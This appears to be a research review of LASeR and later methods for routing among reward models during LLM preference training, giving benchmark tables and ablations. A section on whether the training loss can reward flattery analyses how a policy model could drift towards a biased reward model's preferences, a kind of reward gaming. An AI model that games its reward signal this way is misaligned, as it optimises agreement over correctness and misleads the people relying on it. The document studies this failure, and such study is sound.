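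LASeR offers neither saving over Best RM, which also scores every answer once and doesn't have to switch models. A user who already has a good RM would therefore adopt LASeR for its accuracy rather than its speed.

### Other models, bandits and noisy scores

With Mistral-7B as the policy model, LASeR averaged 60.74% on the reasoning datasets, against 59.30% for Best RM and 57.22% for the score ensemble. Most of its lead over Best RM came from a 3-point lead on StrategyQA. Training Mistral-7B with Qwen alone averaged 59.72% and did slightly better than LASeR on MMLU (62.38% against 62.27%). On WildChat, LASeR won 58.72% of comparisons with Best RM and 73.27% with the score ensemble, similar to its results with Llama-3-8B.

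With Qwen2.5-32B, the largest policy model, and a pool of four RMs of about the same size, LASeR's win rate on WildChat was 54.44% against Best RM and 55.78% against the agreement ensemble. These are the smallest WildChat leads in the paper, but one experiment with a different pool isn't enough to show that the advantage shrinks with scale.

These models and benchmarks are all dated. Zephyr-7B-Alpha came out in 2023 and Llama-3-8B in 2024, and today's leading models answer nearly all of GSM8K correctly. A gain of one or two points for a model that gets three quarters of those problems right may not carry over to a much stronger policy model or to a pool of more accurate RMs.

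The choice of bandit algorithm made little difference to the scores. Nguyen and colleagues report an average of 76.32% on the reasoning datasets with LinUCB and 76.39% with Exp3, the algorithm from DORB. Exp3 ignores the prompts, so there is no sign that using them helped on these datasets. NeuralUCB, which predicts the bandit reward with a neural network instead of a linear formula, reached 76.83%, but training took 10.27 hours on average instead of 5.92. In another experiment, a bandit trained on WildChat chose the RMs for the reasoning datasets without further learning, and the average was 76.24%, practically the same as for a bandit trained on the reasoning datasets.

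When Nguyen and colleagues added up to four more reward models from RewardBench to the pool, LASeR's accuracy stayed almost constant on all three datasets, while the agreement ensemble's fell more steeply.

To test LASeR with unreliable scores, Nguyen and colleagues added random noise to the RMs' scores on GSM8K. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, LASeR lost 0.55 points of accuracy and sequential selection lost 1.6. With Exp3 as the bandit, LASeR lost only 0.26 points. This noise was probably mild. In the first version of the paper, they report that scores on GSM8K averaged −4.30 for preferred answers and −5.99 for rejected ones. If they added the noise to scores on this scale, it would change the order of some close pairs but almost never of a pair with the average gap of 1.69. They also seem to have added noise to all the RMs, in which case LASeR's smaller loss can't be explained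 by the bandit choosing a cleaner one.

One experiment tested more directly whether the bandit can avoid unhelpful signals. Its arms were automatic metrics from ROSCOE, a suite for grading step-by-step reasoning, instead of RMs. When Nguyen and colleagues added metrics that correlate poorly with human judgement, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.13 points with LASeR and by 2.15 points with sequential selection. This is good evidence that LASeR can limit the damage from bad arms, at least compared with a method that has to use every arm in turn.

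The overall gain from choosing among these metrics was small, however. Nguyen and colleagues report a gain of 1.62 points over the baselines, but this is measured against the average of five baselines, one of which is fine-tuning without any metric. LASeR beat the best of the five, which used a single informativeness metric throughout, by 0.34 points.

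## October 2025 to 2026: does the bandit find the reliable reward model?

LASeR could have achieved its higher scores without its bandit finding the RM whose rankings are most often right. Part of the gain could come from mixing several RMs, and the bandit learns from a training loss that involves no human labels. The bandit's choices, and tests that compare them with human judgements, are more direct evidence of whether it finds that RM.

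### What the bandit chose

Nguyen and colleagues found that the bandit's choices on WildChat depended on the kind of prompt. It used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen for creative prompts. For maths, it used Qwen about half the time and OLMo and Eurus only rarely. This fits the RewardBench results, where Qwen trails the other two by nearly 40 points on chat but leads them by 15 to 20 on reasoning. The bandit had no access to those results. However, each WildChat batch contains prompts from a single category, so the bandit only had to learn five broad preferences.

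On GSM8K, the average bandit rewards settled after six to eight iterations, and those for Qwen and Zephyr stayed higher. Each of these two RMs, used alone, also produced a more accurate policy model on GSM8K than Eurus or OLMo did, so low loss coincided with useful labels in this case.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran one test against human judgements. The bandit trained on WildChat chose an RM for each RewardBench prompt, and that RM picked the better of two answers. These picks matched the human labels more often than those of any single RM. A bandit that always chose the same RM could at best have tied with the best single RM, so this bandit must have learned something about which RM suits which prompt.

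A bandit trained on WildChat and then frozen also did nearly as well as LASeR on the reasoning datasets. The table compares it with other ways of choosing an RM.

| How the RM was chosen | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASeR | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |
| LASeR, frozen bandit from WildChat | 85.78 | 74.58 | 68.37 | 76.24 |
| Random selection | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
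| LASeR, bandit rewarded for correctness | 83.04 | 73.12 | 65.46 | 73.87 |
| Average of the four RMs used alone | 82.62 | 71.57 | 66.67 | 73.62 |

The frozen bandit's result eases the worry that LASeR's gains on reasoning tasks depend on the NLL term's bias towards RMs that resemble the policy model. The bandit reward on WildChat doesn't include the NLL term, so the frozen bandit can't have learned its choices from it.

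It is less clear that the bandit needs to match RMs to prompts on these datasets, since Exp3 did just as well without using the prompts. Using Qwen and Zephyr most of the time and the two weaker RMs rarely may be enough. Choosing at random between Qwen and Zephyr would test this, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Rewarding the bandit for correct answers

For the table's fourth row, Nguyen and colleagues used the reasoning datasets' known answers to reward the bandit directly for choosing an RM that ranked a pair well. The bandit reward was 1 if the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one wrong, −1 if it was the other way round, and 0 if both were correct or both wrong. The average fell to 73.87%, below random selection, and on MMLU the policy model did slightly worse than with no preference training. This is the table's most awkward result, because one would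 expect a direct measure of ranking to work better than the training loss.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training loss is the more effective bandit reward. Their conclusion holds for this comparison, but it doesn't explain why information about correctness would do harm.

One possible reason is that only pairs with one right and one wrong answer contribute to the correctness reward. If a policy model gets 80% of its StrategyQA answers right and the answers are independent, only 32% of pairs are of this kind. The real share is probably lower, since answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. A good RM may therefore get about the same reward as a mediocre one. If the bandit then settled on an RM more or less by luck, its expected score would be the average of the four RMs used alone, which is 73.62%. But this can't explain the MMLU score of 65.46%, which is below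 that of every RM used alone.

Another possibility is that a pair's usefulness for training depends on more than correct labels. Two correct solutions can differ in how clearly they reason, but the measure used here doesn't reflect how well an RM ranks them. If so, the training loss may work because it favours labels that the policy model can learn from, and LASeR's gains would then be weaker evidence that the bandit finds the most accurate RM.

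The test also scored the labels, not the policy model trained on them. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used bandit-style algorithms to choose among reward functions for simulated robots. It trained a separate policy for each reward function and judged each policy by the true task reward, such as how fast the robot ran. Within a fixed budget, it found reward functions that performed 56% better on average than those from earlier methods such as EUREKA. DORB's bandit also learned from the quality of the model's output. The closest equivalent for LASeR would be the policy model's accuracy on held-out questions, which the correctness test didn't use.

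### Could the loss reward flattery?

Nguyen and colleagues state that LASeR works only if, on each input, at least one RM in the pool correlates positively with human judgement. If none does, training against any of them will give poor results. The bandit must also find that RM. It might fail to do so when the pool includes an RM built on the policy model itself, which they warn about, because such an RM could get a low loss through familiarity.

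The objection applies to unrelated RMs too. Suppose one RM always prefers the shorter answer and another checks the reasoning. The policy model can learn to prefer short answers within a few batches, after which the first RM's labels produce a low loss. Learning to tell sound reasoning from unsound takes much longer, so the second RM's labels keep producing a higher loss. The bandit would favour the first RM, and each batch labelled by that RM would make the policy model agree with it more.

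Xinle Wu and Yao Lu of the National University of Singapore use nearly the same bandit reward in their method, so the objection applies to it as well. The first version of *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, from October 2025, doesn't discuss the objection. The final version, published at ICLR 2026, makes two arguments in reply. The first is that a flattering RM can keep its loss low only on a narrow range of answers. If the bandit keeps trying other RMs, their labels will move the policy model out of that range, and the flattering RM's loss will rise sharply. The second is that good RMs are more consistent than bad ones, so over a long run their labels should produce a lower and steadier loss.

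The first part depends on the bandit continuing to explore, which LinUCB often failed to do in their own experiments. Wu and Lu suggest that it had too few observations of each RM and that the contexts were too similar. Without continued exploration, LASeR gets little of the protection they describe. The second part helps against erratic RMs but not against the RM that always prefers the shorter answer, because that RM is consistent. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the loss identifies good RMs in practice.

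### The re-test

Wu and Lu tested LASeR with four newer RMs from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Unlike the chat models in the original pool, these were built as RMs. They include Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and an RM based on Mistral. The policy model was a fine-tuned Llama 3.

AlpacaEval-2, MT-Bench and Chat-Arena-Hard consist of open-ended requests, so GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, and 50% means no improvement. The figures for GSM8K and MMLU are accuracies.

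| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| Average of the four RMs used alone | 59.44 | 53.75 | 62.40 | 73.86 | 56.47 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Majority vote of all four RMs | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| Best single RM | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
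| BayesianRouter (Wu and Lu's method) | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

LASeR beat random selection on four of the five benchmarks and lost on MT-Bench by the equivalent of one prompt out of 80. But it trailed both majority vote and the best single RM on all five. A single RM that beats LASeR could also have been chosen in advance, using accuracy on labelled pairs from RewardBench 2. GRM-Llama3.2-3B was the most accurate of the four RMs on those pairs, and it beat LASeR on every benchmark when used alone.

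LASeR's results are close to the average results of the four RMs used alone. They are higher on two benchmarks, lower on two and equal on one. A bandit that settled on an arbitrary RM early in training would produce this result on average, which is consistent with Wu and Lu's remark about LinUCB.

The table is limited evidence for several reasons. Wu and Lu were testing a competitor to their own method, and they don't report the bonus weight they gave LinUCB, which can determine whether it keeps choosing one RM. They trained for a single pass through the prompts, which on GSM8K gives the bandit about 470 choices, compared with about 4,200 in Nguyen and colleagues' ten iterations. They also limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some longer solutions.

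The evidence is thinner than five columns suggest. One trained model supplied the results on all three open-ended benchmarks, so the table rests on three training runs per method, none repeated with other seeds. On GSM8K, LASeR trails the best single RM by seven questions out of 1,319. A gap that small means little on its own, but all five gaps are in the same direction, which counts for something.

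### Replaying labelled pairs

Benchmark scores measure only indirectly whether a router chose well. For a more direct test, Wu and Lu had each method label 2,939 human-labelled pairs from RewardBench 2 as if they were new answers from the policy model. The policy model trained on those labels, and Wu and Lu counted how many of the labels were correct. They kept only pairs that at least one of the four RMs ranked correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%. This filter comes close to guaranteeing the condition that Nguyen and colleagues set for LASeR.

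| Method | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 84.48 |
| LASeR | 85.54 |
| Majority vote | 85.64 |
| BayesianRouter without labelled data | 85.68 |
| Best single RM | 87.65 |
| BayesianRouter without online learning | 87.92 |
| BayesianRouter | 88.23 |

LASeR labelled about 31 more pairs correctly than random selection and about 62 fewer than the best single RM. The bandit therefore closed only about a third of the gap between choosing RMs at random and using the best one throughout.

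The replay was a hard test for a bandit that starts with no knowledge. If each batch had 64 pairs, as in the live runs, LASeR made only about 46 choices among four RMs. The replay can't show how well it would have chosen after thousands of batches.

BayesianRouter avoids this slow start by learning about the RMs before the policy model's training begins. Wu and Lu ran all four RMs on 50,402 human-labelled pairs and recorded which RMs ranked each pair correctly. They used these records to train a vector of weights for each RM and a small language model that turns a prompt and its two answers into a vector *h*. The product of *h* and an RM's weights is high when that RM is likely to rank the pair correctly. LASeR's bandit uses only the prompts to choose an RM, but an RM's mistakes can also depend on the answers.

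During the policy model's training, the router treats each RM's weights as uncertain. It represents them by a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$, and the weights learned from the labelled pairs serve as the starting mean. For every pair, it draws one set of weights per RM,

$$w_n \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_n, \Sigma_n),$$

and picks the RM with the highest $h^\top w_n$. This is Thompson sampling. Suppose one RM has a predicted payoff of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second will draw the higher value about 38% of the time, so the router keeps trying it until the estimate becomes more certain.

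The chosen RM labels the pair, the policy model trains on it, and the DPO loss updates that RM's distribution. Before the update, Wu and Lu subtract the pair's loss from the average loss of its batch. This stops an RM from getting credit just because the router chose it late, when all losses were lower, since different RMs label different pairs in the same batch. LASeR can't make this correction because it uses one RM for the whole batch.

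Most of the router's accuracy in the replay comes from the labelled data. Using only that data, it got 87.92% of the labels right, and learning from the loss during training added only 0.31 points. Without the labelled data it got 85.68%, labelling only four more pairs correctly than LASeR. So when the router had only the loss to learn from, Thompson sampling and a separate choice for each pair made almost no difference to accuracy.

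Learning from the loss mattered more in the live runs, where the policy model wrote its own answers. On AlpacaEval-2, the full router scored 63.23%, compared with 61.61% without online learning and 60.99% without the labelled data. Removing either one lowered the score on all five benchmarks, and removing the labelled data lowered it more.

This dependence on labels loses one of LASeR's advantages, that users need no labelled data to choose an RM. Wu and Lu had about 17 times as many labelled examples as Nguyen and colleagues had for their unsuccessful classifier, and they also used the answers as input. Even so, their router's lead over the best single RM shrinks on unfamiliar data. On held-out pairs from one of its training datasets, the router without online learning was right 90.31% of the time, against 81.43% for the best single RM. On the RewardBench 2 pairs, it led by only 0.27 points.

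Wu and Lu also improved the loss-based bandit reward without using labelled data. In this variant, every RM labels every pair, and the chosen RM gets a bandit reward of 1 if its loss is no higher than the average across RMs, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy rose from 85.68% to 87.72%, about the same as the best single RM. Comparing the chosen RM with a random sample of three RMs instead gave 87.38%. Both variants lose much of the efficiency of using one RM at a time.

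This result bears on the flattery objection, because this variant chose well even though it rewards flattery almost by definition. A pair can have only two labels, so a given policy model can have only two losses on it, and the lower loss belongs to the label that the policy model already favours. If Wu and Lu computed all the losses with the same policy model, as they presumably did, an RM in this variant gets a reward of 1 exactly when it agrees with the policy model or when all the RMs agree with one another.

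This probably happened because the four RMs were right on 78% to 88% of the pairs, so their labels mostly pushed the policy model in the right direction and agreement with it became a sign of accuracy. If most of the pool shared an error, agreement would stop being a sign of accuracy, because the policy model would learn the error and agreement with it would then favor the RMs that had it. The replay also couldn't test Wu and Lu's claim that exploration exposes flatterers, because the answers were fixed in advance and didn't change with the policy model.

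### How current reward models differ

A router can help only if different RMs are good at different things. Wu and Lu's results on the RewardBench 2 pairs show how far this was true of their pool. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly. "Focus" tests whether an RM prefers answers that stay on topic.

| RM | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
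| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 75.44 | 59.22 | 78.76 | 85.10 | 75.61 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 84.33 | 68.44 | 81.18 | 96.00 | 95.73 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 80.04 | 67.38 | 79.03 | 97.60 | 90.85 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 77.64 | 70.92 | 90.05 | 92.70 | 92.38 |

Skywork has a large lead in maths, but elsewhere GRM-Llama3.2-3B is the best or within three points of the best. The Mistral-based RM is the worst in every column, so another RM would probably have done better on any batch it labels. The RMs in the original pool had more sharply contrasting strengths, so LASeR had much more to gain from switching between them. This may be one reason it beat the best single RM in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments but not in the re-test.

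Larger RMs also have different strengths. According to Wu and Lu, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first overall on RewardBench 2 and beats the runner-up, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, on maths and safety, but does worse on factuality.

Other researchers have tried to exploit such differences without using the training loss. Xu et al. (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, score most pairs with a fast RM and send those with uncertain scores to a stronger, more expensive language model. On RM benchmarks, this was significantly more accurate than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

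*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent based on GPT-5 to choose the RM by comparing each request with descriptions of the available models. On RewardBench 2, where an RM has to find the best of four answers, the RMs it chose were right 90.44% of the time, compared with 87.19% for the best single RM and 87.44% for an ensemble. These figures aren't comparable with Wu and Lu's, which come from finding the better of two answers. But they suggest that a capable language model can learn a good deal about an RM's strengths from its description alone.

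However, an RM with high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't always train a policy model well. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policy models on a mixture of maths, coding, translation and chat. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the only RM, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.50% to 11.30%. Qwen3-8B's fell from 31.99% to zero, even though its score on a harder maths dataset rose from 19.80% to 35.80%. This was probably because its answers no longer had the format the test expected, not because it had lost the ability to do school maths.

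When Feng and colleagues let their agent choose the rewards, which could include programs that check maths answers, Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.61% on GSM8K. But checking answers wasn't enough by itself to improve both models. When they instead used a hand-picked reward for each task, which for maths was an exact check of the final number, Qwen3-8B rose to 95.30% but Llama-3.1-8B fell to 42.38%.
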